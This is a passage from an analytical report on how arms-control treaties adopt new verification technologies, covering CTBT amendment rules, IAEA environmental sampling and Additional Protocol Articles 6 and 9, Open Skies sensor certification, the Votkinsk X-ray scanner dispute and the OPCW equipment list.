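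Article VII lets parties propose amendments and technical changes only after the treaty enters into force, so they cannot yet do either. There is also no Conference to adopt a plan for noble gases and no Executive Council to consider a request for an inspection. States that have ratified the treaty do not yet owe one another the cooperation described in paragraph 11. If a host and the preparatory body agree to relocate a station in the meantime, the annex still lists the old site. The drafters could have let signatories make at least technical changes before entry into force, but they made every procedure for change conditional on it.

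Paragraph 11 remains untested because the treaty has not entered into force. The network still uses the four technologies of 1996, but no state has been able to propose satellites under the amendment rule, so their absence is not evidence that the rule blocks them. The delay does show that an adoption clause can go unused for decades when it depends on a treaty's entry into force.

Construction of the monitoring system has gone ahead even though the treaty is not in force. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to prepare the system. The planned system has 337 facilities, made up of 16 laboratories and 321 stations: 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 80 radionuclide stations, 11 hydroacoustic stations and 60 infrasound stations. By the mid-2020s the Commission had certified more than 300 of these facilities as meeting its technical requirements. Noble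 gas detection was further behind, with about 25 of the 40 systems certified in the early 2020s.

Completing the remaining stations depends largely on their host countries. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), the head of the Commission's secretariat attended a ceremony in Beijing in October 2025 to launch the certification of two auxiliary seismic stations, AS22 and AS23. Seismic monitoring is the oldest and least disputed technology in the network. Even a method that every negotiator accepted can take almost thirty years to reach all its sites.

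In its work on new methods, the Commission has mainly tried to improve the existing four. It has tested new, more sensitive xenon detectors and developed software that combines signals from different kinds of station. Since 2011 it has also held a scientific conference every two years, where researchers present other techniques, including the use of satellite data. Governments can use this work to learn what a new technology would cost and how well it performs, which is roughly the examination that paragraph 11 calls for. The Commission cannot add satellites or pulse sensors to the treaty's network.

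## Nuclear safeguards: new techniques once proved and approved

Nuclear safeguards agreements, unlike the test-ban treaty, are in force almost everywhere, so states and inspectors have been able to try out their adoption clauses. Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to make sure that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty concludes its own agreement with the IAEA, based on INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s.

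Paragraph 6 of the model requires the IAEA to "take full account of technological developments" in safeguards and to monitor the flow of nuclear material with instruments at certain strategic points "to the extent that present or future technology permits". The agreement between Iran and the IAEA repeats these words as a binding duty.

Paragraph 6 places the duty on the Agency and does not oblige a state to study or propose new methods. But the state has promised to accept safeguards on the agreed terms, and paragraph 74(e) lets inspectors use other objective methods once they have been shown to be technically feasible. Together the two paragraphs make a fairly strong adoption clause, because the Agency's staff, the Secretariat, can find a technique, show that it works and start using it without a vote of the Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the Agency. *Review of the Negotiation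 of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) records an American statement that by late 1996 the Board had approved a new technology under the model only twice.

The drafters limited this freedom in two ways. Routine inspections cover only strategic points, which the Agency selects when it examines a plant's design, so a better instrument does not give inspectors access to another room. And if the Board classifies a new material as nuclear material, the change binds only the states that accept it. The Agency can therefore change how it inspects, but not what it inspects, without asking each state. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) shows that the Agency's older system, from 1965, promised only a periodic review in the light of experience and new technology. Agreements based on an earlier version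 kept the old rules unless all the states concerned asked for the new ones.

### Swabs after Iraq

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while its safeguards agreement was in force. Some of the work had taken place in buildings next to those the Agency was inspecting, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in the first volume of the same *Review*. The agreement largely confined inspectors to agreed points in declared plants and gave them little information about the rest of the country. The Agency began looking for ways to detect undeclared nuclear work, and the main new technique it found was environmental sampling.

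Nuclear work sheds tiny particles that settle on nearby surfaces. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth and sends the cloth to the Agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there give it a code number to keep its origin confidential, search it for particles of uranium or plutonium, and measure which isotopes (variants of an element) the particles contain. To find the particles, they can spread the material over a film and expose it to neutrons from a reactor. The neutrons split some of the uranium and plutonium atoms, leaving tracks in the film that show where the particles are.

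The isotopes show what kind of work took place. A plant declared to make only low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, should not leave particles of the highly enriched uranium used in bombs. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019) explain in the safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* that the proportions of certain isotopes can even show when someone last separated plutonium chemically. Field trials in the mid-1990s, including one at the K-25 enrichment site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, suggested that swabs could reveal the enrichment levels a plant had produced.

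The Agency also had to decide whether existing agreements allowed it to use the technique. In February 1995 the Secretariat described two readings of them. On the broad reading, the Agency's duty to check that states had declared everything implied the power to do so. On the narrow reading, the Agency had only the powers that the agreements stated explicitly. Spain favoured the broad reading and suggested that the Board might issue a declaration interpreting the agreements. Egypt preferred the narrow one. The Secretariat urged caution because each agreement is a contract between the Agency and a state, and the Agency could not reinterpret it alone. It also did not want to depend on voluntary permission, which states could withdraw.

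The Secretariat therefore divided its proposals. In June 1995 the Board approved the measures that the Agency could take under its existing authority, and the rest went into a new legal agreement.

| | Existing authority was enough | New authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | Where inspectors could already go | At other places in the state |
| Access | Unannounced routine inspections at strategic points | Other buildings on a nuclear site, and places away from it |
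| Equipment | Unattended instruments and remote transmission of data | Direct satellite links in states that lacked such systems |
| Information | Design details and operating records of nuclear plants | Uranium mines, equipment factories, and research without nuclear material |

Whether inspectors needed new authority to take swab samples depended on the location rather than the technique. Paragraphs 6 and 74(e) allowed them to swab strategic points in a declared plant, but they needed new authority to do the same in an equipment factory.

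Swabbing is now routine at enrichment plants, where inspectors take baseline samples and then resample periodically. They also swab hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive material, to confirm that nobody has been separating plutonium there. In 2004 the Agency found traces of enriched uranium at suspected enrichment sites in Iran, which cast doubt on whether Iran had declared everything. Iran had at one stage refused sampling, and allowed it only after dismantling equipment at one site and renovating another. A state that can delay inspectors may therefore be able to weaken even a well-proven technique.

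Remote monitoring met more resistance. According to the Secretariat's legal analysis, existing agreements allowed it, but Rosenthal and colleagues note in the textbook that states do not have to let the Agency send data off-site. The Agency has to negotiate this for each plant. Paragraph 6 obliges it to use good instruments but does not settle every question about where their data may go. By the end of 2016, the Agency was nevertheless receiving 887 streams of data from 122 facilities in 25 states.

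### Article 6: techniques that the Board has agreed

The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540) supplements a state's safeguards agreement, and each state concludes it separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It gives inspectors "complementary access" to places that routine inspections do not reach, and Article 6 lists what they may do there, such as taking swabs and using radiation detectors. At places the state has declared, they may also use other objective measures if these have been shown to be feasible, the IAEA's Board of Governors has agreed to their use, and the IAEA has consulted the state.

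The Secretariat's draft had required only technical feasibility, as paragraph 74(e) does. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Slovakia, Spain and Syria asked that any new measure require the agreement of both the Agency and the state concerned. Slovakia worried that unfamiliar equipment might harm health, the environment or property. Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that states would trust the Agency's results only if they knew its techniques. Brazil and Syria thought their laws might forbid some of the techniques.

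Germany proposed approval by the Board instead, because it considered it unacceptable for inspectors to use a measure in some states but not in others. The Secretariat also preferred Board approval over separate agreements with each state, for the sake of uniformity. Belgium objected that the Board might decide on a matter affecting Belgium at a time when the country had no seat, and Germany replied that the Board's rules allowed every state to contribute to the discussion. The United States, Greece and New Zealand opposed both proposals. Greece thought the Board would get bogged down in technical detail, and New Zealand feared delays.

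The negotiators accepted Germany's proposal and added consultation with the state to accommodate Belgium. Germany explained that the Board would approve a measure in general, not each use of it, and that "agreed" meant "reviewed without objection". This gave the Board a smaller role than the wording suggests. No delegation disputed Germany's explanation, so Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board does not need to take a formal decision. If a governor did object, the Board could presumably settle the matter by vote, which on most questions requires a simple majority.

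A state keeps a veto over new techniques only at locations that the Agency chooses and the state has not declared. Inspectors must start there with environmental samples. If these do not resolve the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors, but any further technique needs the state's agreement, and the Board has no role. The negotiators thus gave states the most control over new tools at the places where a hidden programme is most likely to be.

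Compared with a complete adoption clause, Article 6 is weakest in its test for new measures. The Secretariat has to demonstrate that a measure is feasible, but the Protocol sets no error rates, names no independent laboratory and does not specify how much evidence is enough. The Board can ask for more evidence, and inspectors cannot use the measure until the Board agrees.

The negotiators' choice of uniform rules may also have discouraged some states from joining. At the end of 2025 the Protocol was in force for 144 states, according to the NPT Briefing Book, but not for six of the nine that had wanted a veto over new measures: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Syria. These six had other objections to the Protocol, so Article 6 alone probably did not keep them out. But a state that loses an argument over an adoption clause can stay outside the agreement, and the Board's decisions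 under that clause will then not bind it.

### Article 9: a duty that waits for approval

The Protocol distinguishes two kinds of environmental sampling. In location-specific sampling, inspectors examine one place and its immediate surroundings. In wide-area sampling, they collect air, water, soil, vegetation or swabs at a set of locations in order to judge whether there is undeclared nuclear work anywhere in a large region. Inspectors could use the first kind as soon as a state's protocol entered into force. For the second, Article 9 creates a duty that begins only after several steps:

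1. The Board approves the use of wide-area sampling and the procedures for it. In practice the Secretariat would have to prepare both.
2. The Agency consults the state.
3. The Agency specifies the locations where it wants to take samples.
4. The state gives access. If it cannot, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the Agency at alternative locations.

The Secretariat's first draft was much broader and would have let the Agency take samples over any area without giving a purpose. In March 1996 Mexico called wide-area sampling excessive and said the Agency should use it only when there was full confidence that it worked and it would save the states concerned money. In June China opposed including the technique at all, because nobody had established that it was feasible and it raised questions of security, confidentiality and cost. European governments worried that, because their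 borders are close together and their rivers cross several countries, a sample taken in one state might contain traces from a plant in another.

In January 1997 Germany suggested a separate article that would keep the duty but suspend it until the Board approved the technique and its procedures. Belgium, Spain and Germany wanted the text to require that a technique be feasible and cost-effective before it was approved, and Britain also wanted proof of cost-effectiveness. The United States opposed naming these conditions, and Germany and the chairman came to agree. Belgium then raised a version of the blank-cheque objection. The United States replied that legal texts often provide for future possibilities, and the Secretariat pointed out that with the article in place, no amendment would be needed if the technology improved. Belgium settled for a requirement to consult the state.

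The phrase "every reasonable effort" came from a different dispute, in which Germany and others feared that their constitutions would not let them send inspectors onto private land. The negotiators rejected a general exception for constitutional law and instead used this phrase for places without nuclear material, where wide-area sampling would take place. A state that meets a legal obstacle must therefore offer another location.

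Japan wanted the procedures to be very detailed and to cover, for example, how the Agency and the state would choose sampling locations. Australia thought the procedures might limit access to working hours and let officials accompany the inspectors. The negotiators left all of this to the Board, so a state that ratifies the Protocol knows what the Agency will look for but not how many samplers it may have to admit, or where.

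Article 9 resembles a trigger based on validation, but it sets no test for a technique to pass. Article 6 requires technical feasibility, while under Article 9 the Board may approve a poor technique or ignore a good one. Rosenthal and colleagues still expect the Board to consider feasibility and cost, because the negotiators disagreed only about whether to write these criteria into the text. Inspectors do not use a technique unless the Board approves it, but nobody has to submit a proposal and the Board has no deadline for considering one.

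### Cost, detection and twenty years without approval

By the end of 2017, twenty years after adopting the Protocol, the Board had still not approved wide-area sampling. Rosenthal and colleagues name cost as a major reason. They cite a study by several countries' safeguards support programmes, which found that wide-area techniques could be expensive even under the best conditions. The study found that the most promising version was air sampling to detect secret reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

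On a rough calculation, an imaginary country of 500,000 square kilometres, about the size of Spain, would need 200 air samplers if one were placed in every square of 50 by 50 kilometres. The test-ban treaty's network, by comparison, has 80 radionuclide stations planned for the whole world. Collecting one sample a week from each of the 200 samplers would produce 10,400 samples a year. If one sample in a thousand gave a false alarm, the Agency would have about ten alarms a year to investigate in that country alone. Real samplers might cover more or less ground, depending on the wind, the terrain and the size of the plant they are meant to find.

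The Board would also be paying for a system with a serious gap, since it might catch a state making plutonium but miss one enriching uranium. Reprocessing releases noble gases that can travel a long way, but a centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning cylinders, gives off very little. It also needs only modest amounts of electricity and fits underground. In 1993 the JASON group, which advises the American government on science, knew of no signature of centrifuge enrichment observable from a distance, barring an accidental release.

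Drones might make collecting samples cheaper, since they could scan large areas and take samples when instructed. The Agency would still have to pay to analyse every sample, and Rosenthal and colleagues think this and other costs might keep the method too expensive.

### How American law prepared for approval

Congress wrote rules for wide-area sampling in 2006, before the American protocol entered into force in 2009. Under the U.S. Code's *Environmental Sampling* provisions, Congress has no vote on the Board's approval of sampling methods, but the President must notify the relevant committees within 30 days of that approval. The notice must describe the approved methods, assess how well they can detect and identify nuclear activities, and state whether the Agency may use them in the United States.

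A second provision is based on the national security exclusion in the American protocol. It forbids wide-area sampling at any specified American location unless the President determines, and reports to Congress, that three conditions are met. The sampling must be necessary to improve the Agency's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a state without nuclear weapons. It must not give the Agency access to places, activities or information of direct national security significance. The United States must also have either requested the sampling or had enough opportunity to consult the Agency.

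The first condition is the hardest to meet, because sampling in Nevada would rarely help find a secret plant abroad. It might help if the Agency needed to calibrate a method near a known nuclear site or measure how much material drifts across a border. Congress also specified in the law that setting a good example for other countries or building political support for sampling does not make it "necessary".

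The law applies the same three conditions to location-specific sampling, which needs no further approval by the Board. Congress was therefore guarding against any sampling by inspectors in the United States, even with a method they already used elsewhere. The United States could make such exceptions because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it has no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept safeguards. If states without nuclear weapons wrote similar laws, Article 9 would require very little of them. American negotiators had kept conditions on feasibility and cost out of the article in 1997, but in 2006 Congress set much stricter conditions for sampling in the United States.

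### Modern technologies in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers contains a shorter and more open-ended adoption clause. For at least 15 years, Iran was to permit the Agency to use online enrichment measurement and electronic seals that transmit their status, along with "other IAEA approved and certified modern technologies". Iran was also to help the Agency collect readings automatically from its installed instruments.

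This clause names two tools that were ready to use and adds an open category for later ones. The Agency decides whether to certify a later tool, and Iran is then supposed to permit its use without a further agreement. The text does not specify whether the Board or the Secretariat approves a technology. Technologies must also be in line with internationally accepted Agency practice, so Iran could have objected to a device that inspectors used nowhere else. That condition protects a state from being singled out, but makes it harder for the Agency to introduce a technology for the first time.

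The Agency installed an online enrichment monitor at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016. The device sits on a pipe that carries uranium gas and counts gamma rays at a characteristic energy emitted by uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. Pressure and temperature sensors show the total amount of gas in the pipe, and the device calculates the enrichment level from the two figures. Inspectors could then check continuously that Iran was staying below the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent, instead of taking samples and waiting for laboratory results as they had before. The Agency also installed electronic seals and surveillance cameras.

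These were mostly tools that the deal named or that the Agency already used elsewhere, so their installation is little evidence of whether Iran would have accepted an unfamiliar device under the open category. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped implementing its extra monitoring commitments in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the enrichment monitor and 27 cameras removed. The deal was a political arrangement, not a treaty, and Iran tied its cooperation to sanctions relief. Under the clause, the Agency quickly installed modern equipment at Natanz, but Iran let it stay only as long as it thought the deal was worthwhile.

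### Why swabs spread and wide-area sampling did not

Both kinds of environmental sampling came out of the same reform programme and depend on the same laboratory science. Differences in access and cost explain most of what happened next. Inspectors were already visiting enrichment plants, so swabbing added a few minutes and the cost of laboratory analysis to each visit. Wide-area sampling would need many new collection points in places the Agency had no other reason to visit.

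Once the Board had approved the first group of measures in 1995, the Agency could use swabs under existing agreements. The measures that needed the Additional Protocol spread much more slowly because each state had to accept it separately. By the end of 2000, only 18 protocols were in force. Drafters who give inspectors a broad right to use new instruments can save years of later negotiation, but only for the places and subjects the original agreement covers.

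Inaction also has different effects under the two clauses. Paragraphs 6 and 74(e) give the Agency a duty to keep up with technology, and its staff can act on that duty unless someone stops them. Nothing happens under Article 9 until the Board acts, so governments that dislike the cost or the intrusion can prevent change by leaving the subject off the agenda.

The twenty years without approval do not prove that Article 9 failed. If wide-area sampling costs too much for what it detects, the Board was right to wait, and the article kept an unready technique out of use while allowing for its later approval. The article would face a harder test if drones or cheaper analysis made the technique practical and some governments still did not want it, because they could block it without having to explain why.

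## Equipment lists and the commissions that update them

Some treaties allow inspectors to use only the instruments on an agreed list. A standing commission, a body of the parties that meets regularly to settle how to carry out the treaty, can add to the list without amending the treaty. With a list, the host knows what inspectors may bring, and inspectors don't have to argue for each instrument when they arrive.

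Nuclear safeguards have an agency whose staff look for new techniques and test them. The Treaty on Open Skies and the American-Soviet missile treaties had no such agency, so governments had to propose, test and approve each instrument themselves.

### The Open Skies sensors

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in March 1992 and in force since January 2002, lets its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory and record images of the ground. Each party must accept a yearly quota of flights, which was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Any party can obtain copies of the images from any flight.

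The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) allows four types of sensor and limits how much detail each may record.

| Sensor | What it records | Finest detail allowed | Recording medium in the 1992 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Still photographs | 30 centimetres | Black-and-white film |
| Video camera | Images shown live on board | 30 centimetres | Magnetic tape |
| Infrared line scanner | Heat given off by objects | 50 centimetres | Black-and-white film or magnetic tape |
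| Synthetic aperture radar | Radar images, even at night or through cloud | 3 metres | Magnetic tape |

Spitzer (2011) writes in *Open Skies in Turbulence* that these limits let an observer reliably identify a tank or combat aircraft but not study it closely. According to an American analysis of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website, the limits exist to keep out sensors that would reveal too much and to define what a host must supply if it insists that visitors use the host's aircraft. Sensors must also be commercially available to all parties, and the aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting radio signals.

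The limits apply to the image, so a better camera has to fly higher. If a camera can just separate two objects 30 centimetres apart from 3,000 metres, it could separate objects about 15 centimetres apart from 1,500 metres. That would break the limit, so the crew may not use it below 3,000 metres. A sharper camera that achieves 30 centimetres from 6,000 metres has to stay above 6,000. It records no finer detail, but with the same angle of view its pictures cover a strip twice as wide. Cloud is also more likely to block its view, so some states have chosen cameras suited to low flight. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) lists a Russian configuration that can operate at 1,130 metres and a Canadian and French one at 1,210.

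Because the treaty limits camera performance and does not name models, a party can replace a camera with a newer one of the same type on 90 days' notice. The camera must first pass certification under rules that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Experts from other parties examine the aircraft on the ground, watch a test flight over a target painted with black and white bars, and help calculate the minimum flight height. The camera counts as certified unless the participating states cannot agree on the report. States that do not attend cannot reject the result, but a single attending state can keep the aircraft out of use until the dispute is resolved.

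The drafters also phased in some of the sensors. Until the end of 2005, states could use infrared scanners only if both the observer and the host agreed, and a host that supplied the aircraft had to fit only one panoramic camera or a pair of ordinary ones. After that date, such a host had to provide all four types of sensor. The change had little effect. In 2005, according to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), no party had certified an infrared scanner or a radar. Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, found only optical and video cameras in use in 2021. A host could avoid supplying infrared and radar sensors by letting visitors bring their own aircraft, and no party had to buy them for its own flights.

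### What the Open Skies commission could change

The Open Skies Consultative Commission, in which every party has a seat, may add new types of sensor and raise the limits on existing ones. The treaty states that these changes are not amendments, which need the approval of all parties and then ratification. A sensor change requires only that no party object in the commission, so any government can still block it, but national legislatures do not vote on it.

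Governments have considered adding air sampling and multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light separately. Spitzer describes a 2011 proposal by two American physicists, Sidney Drell and Christopher Stubbs, for four additions:

- sampling of atmospheric gases
- sampling of airborne particles
- sharper optical and infrared images
- a laser technique for identifying materials.

Air sampling could help to find secret production of nuclear or chemical weapons. Spitzer favoured it but called the political obstacles enormous, and Graef reports that analysts were still proposing it ten years later. Russia regarded the 30-centimetre limit as "enshrined" in the treaty, although the text lets the commission change it.

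The parties had agreed to flights that let their neighbours look for tanks and aircraft. Adding a device that collected gas over a chemical plant would have turned those flights into inspections of industry. Requiring consensus was probably right for a change of that size, but it was a heavier burden when the parties only wanted to replace film.

### From film to digital cameras

In the treaty's early years, observers used black-and-white film cameras, some of them 1970s models. The commission's working group on sensors did not meet between 1997 and February 2005. Three of the commission's technical decisions, on video, infrared and recording media, were due to expire at the end of that year, and governments had to rewrite them.

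According to the OSCE report, the group finished two things before the end of 2005: new rules on recording media, which allowed DVDs and hard drives, and a common format for digital data. It finished the infrared rules in 2007, after flight trials in Turkey and Sardinia. The group then turned to digital cameras, since film was becoming obsolete and Kodak would soon stop making two of the three films it produced for Open Skies. In 2008 seven manufacturers showed the group their cameras, and the United States arranged test flights over a calibration target in Ohio and shared the data with all members.

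In May 2010 the commission adopted a decision allowing digital cameras. According to Spitzer, this followed four years of discussions and tests that began in 2006, most of them needed to overcome Russian reservations. An expiry date seems to have prompted the group to resume work, but governments were still slow to agree.

The commission admitted digital aerial cameras as video cameras, even though they take still pictures. This label avoided a legal problem. The treaty's main text prescribes film for optical cameras, and the commission's power to update sensors does not mention that rule. If the parties had called the new instruments optical cameras, someone could have argued that admitting them required amending the treaty. Drafters who write a recording medium into a treaty's main text may unintentionally create this difficulty for their successors.

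Russia, which had been the most hesitant, was the first to order digital cameras under the new rules. Before anyone could certify them, a dispute over Cyprus stopped the commission's work. Cyprus had applied to join the treaty in 2002, and Turkey had blocked the application. From January 2011 Turkey refused to accept any agenda that mentioned the application, while Greece refused any that left it out. The commission adopted flight quotas for 2012 in October 2011, but Spitzer describes it as paralysed until July 2012.

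By June 2014, about eight years after the working group took up the subject, all 34 parties had certified Russia's digital equipment for its An-30B aircraft, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. In June 2016, 64 experts from 22 states certified digital cameras on the An-30B and the longer-range Tu-154M. Russian officials told Ruaviation that they had run about 300 ground and flight tests over three years and shared the results with all parties.

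### The American dispute over certification

As Russia moved to digital cameras, some American defence officials feared that it would gather better intelligence over the United States. They had some grounds for concern. The cameras admitted in 2010 can have up to four colour channels, one of them near infrared, as Spitzer notes, while the film was black and white. Analysts can also search digital images by computer without first developing and scanning film. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, replied that the new cameras had the same 30-centimetre limit as the old ones and added no capability. This is correct only for resolution. However, all parties had accepted these cameras in 2010 and could buy them.

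A legislature that has no vote on a technical change can still withhold the funds to implement it. Members of Congress tried to slow certification in this way. A Senate bill of 2015–16, the *Open Skies Treaty Compliance Assurance Act*, would have barred spending on approving any new Russian sensor until the President certified, among other things, that the sensor stayed within the treaty's limits. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in committee. In August 2018 a defence act set conditions on money for America's own digital cameras and for carrying out some of the commission's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*.

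In September 2018 Russia presented its new Tu-214 for certification. The United States refused to sign the report and gave no reason. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, it was the only one of the 23 participating states to refuse, although it had accepted the same camera on two other Russian aircraft in 2016. The United States reversed its decision on 18 September. A State Department official told Defense News that a review by American and allied experts had found the aircraft and sensor met every requirement (*US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft*, 2018). An American representative signed on 24 September, TASS reported.

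This dispute lasted only about two weeks, but it exposed a weakness in the certification rule. The rule sets a clear test, with targets and a formula, yet a state can withhold its signature without showing that the sensor failed. The drafters could have required a refusing state to name the requirement that the sensor did not meet, and allowed the aircraft to fly if the state named none within a set time.

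The treaty has a default of this kind for flight quotas. If the parties cannot agree on a state's quotas within three weeks, the previous year's quotas continue. Despite this default, a Georgian veto in a dispute over Russian flights stopped all observation flights in 2018, according to Spitzer.

### After the two largest parties left

The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. The remaining 32 parties kept the rules on digital cameras but lost access to the territory they most wanted to see. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over one another. The US Air Force put its two observation aircraft in storage in Arizona in 2021. Russia's digital aircraft, the first to benefit from the 2010 decision, no longer had a role under the treaty.

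Data sharing contributed to Russia's departure. The parties had spent years agreeing on what a camera could record, but Russia's final objection was about who would see the images. After the United States left, Russia demanded written promises that the other parties would not pass it images of Russian territory. Sixteen European states rejected Russia's deadline but offered to continue talks in the commission.

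Germany had bought a new Airbus with digital cameras and used it in July 2021 to photograph flood damage at home, outside the treaty. Graef expected the German aircraft and a Romanian one to become available for treaty flights in late 2022, but by then there were far fewer of these flights to make.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making a permitted intercontinental missile. Missiles left the plant by rail in sealed canisters, so the treaty allowed American inspectors at the gate to image their contents. The inspectors planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar.

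Here the parties had accepted imaging when they signed, so they did not need a commission to approve a new type of tool, but they still had to agree on the equipment and how to run it. The inspectors arrived in July 1988. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, a year after the treaty took effect Soviet officials still had to approve the machine's technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings, and the Americans had to ship and test it. Soviet officials would then have to approve the equipment and procedures again before scanning could begin. Lifflander (2015) recalls that CargoScan was the only part of the verification system behind schedule.

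In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that authorised the equipment and procedures. But in late February 1990 Soviet officials raised new concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The last concern was presumably that the Americans could study stored images at length in Washington. The American commander replied that the treaty and the memorandum already settled these points.

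On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Soviet side would not let it enter the scanner, and both sides agreed to keep it in a building at the gate, under American watch, while their governments conferred. On 9 March plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The inspectors used a fallback in the treaty's inspection protocol to have the canister opened so they could look inside. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, after inspectors measured their railcars by hand.

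US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the experts agreed in five days on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do its job. It was scanning railcars by the end of March.

The crisis ended quickly because both governments wanted the treaty to work and the remaining questions were narrow. Opening the canister also gave the Americans some evidence in the meantime and gave the Soviets a reason to prefer the scanner, which kept the missile covered. The drafters erred by leaving room for a second approval without setting a deadline for it. A treaty that names a tool could also let inspectors use it under provisional procedures if the parties have not agreed on final ones by a set date.

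### What the missile treaties' commissions could agree

The INF Treaty set up a Special Verification Commission, which met at the request of either side. Under Article XIII, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), its tasks were to resolve questions about compliance and to agree on measures "necessary to improve the viability and effectiveness of this Treaty". Inspectors at Votkinsk reported practical problems to their governments, which raised them at the commission in Geneva. This work produced the memorandum of December 1989.

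Later treaties on long-range weapons used almost the same formula and stated its limit explicitly. START, signed in 1991, created a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, created a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Both commissions could agree on additional measures to improve their treaty's viability and effectiveness. They could also change the detailed protocols without an amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

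New START shows where this limit might fall. Its inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. The commission could presumably have replaced an old detector with a better one for the same check. A device that examined the warheads themselves would have revealed things that neither side had agreed to show, and each would probably have insisted on an amendment. It is unclear where the line falls between those two cases. The commission had only two members, so it could act only if both thought a change was minor or were at least willing to treat it as minor.

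The commissions also could not act when one side stayed away or would not agree. In 2016 the United States convened the INF commission over a Russian missile that it considered illegal, but meetings that year and in 2017 did not settle the dispute, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Russia called off a session of the New START commission planned for November 2022, suspended its participation in the treaty three months later, and did not resume inspections before the treaty expired in February 2026.

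UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from the older treaties that resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique. It adds that technical solutions can make more serious disputes politically easier to settle when both sides want to avoid one. Votkinsk fits that description well, but the INF missile dispute does not, because the governments disagreed about whether a missile was legal at all and a better scanner would have been of little use.

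### The chemical inspectors' list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has its own inspectorate at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, prepare and update the list of approved equipment, and the Conference of all the parties approves it. If the Conference cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, so no single state can keep an instrument off the list. In practice, though, the parties try hard to avoid a vote.

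The Conference of the States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention approved the first list of inspection equipment in May 1997, within weeks of the treaty's entry into force, because a preparatory commission had been working on the list since 1993. The Conference did not adopt a procedure for updating the list until October 2002. The Convention's scientific board can recommend instruments but not approve them.

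Once an instrument is on the list, the host state may not stop inspectors from bringing it to a site if the Secretariat considers it necessary for the inspection. The host may examine the instrument at the point of entry, but only to check that it matches the approved description and carries the Secretariat's authentication. It may refuse an instrument that fails this check.

One of the inspectors' main tools is a portable gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies each from the fragments it breaks into. At a commercial plant, it could reveal trade secrets as well as nerve agents. Inspectors can therefore run it with software that compares the sample with an approved library and reports only the matches. Experts check new library entries, and the OPCW's Executive Council approves them.

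The library also has to be updated when the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals change. In November 2019, after the poisonings in Salisbury, the parties agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to those lists, effective June 2020. Inspectors using software restricted to the library cannot identify a Novichok on site until the library contains data on it. New data can therefore give the same hardware a new use without any change to the equipment list, but a delay in approving data can limit inspectors as much as lacking an instrument.

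Inspectors have also improvised with the host's help. In 2013, fighting kept them from reaching a Syrian site near Aleppo, so Syrian personnel filmed it with a sealed camera that recorded its position and the time. A host that wants to prove its compliance may accept methods that no commission would have required.

### Where a state can say no

The three arrangements differ most in how many chances they give a state to block a tool.

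| | Open Skies: new sensor type | Votkinsk scanner | Chemical equipment list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | Any party | The United States, under a right in the treaty | The Technical Secretariat |
| Who tests it | The parties | The United States, with Soviet approval | The Technical Secretariat |
| Who decides | All parties, by consensus | Both governments | The Conference, by two-thirds if necessary |
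| What the host may check | Whether the sensor meets the limits | Equipment and procedures | Whether the device matches its approved description |
| If nobody decides | The old sensors stay in use | Measurement by hand and, in some cases, an opened canister | The old list stays in use |

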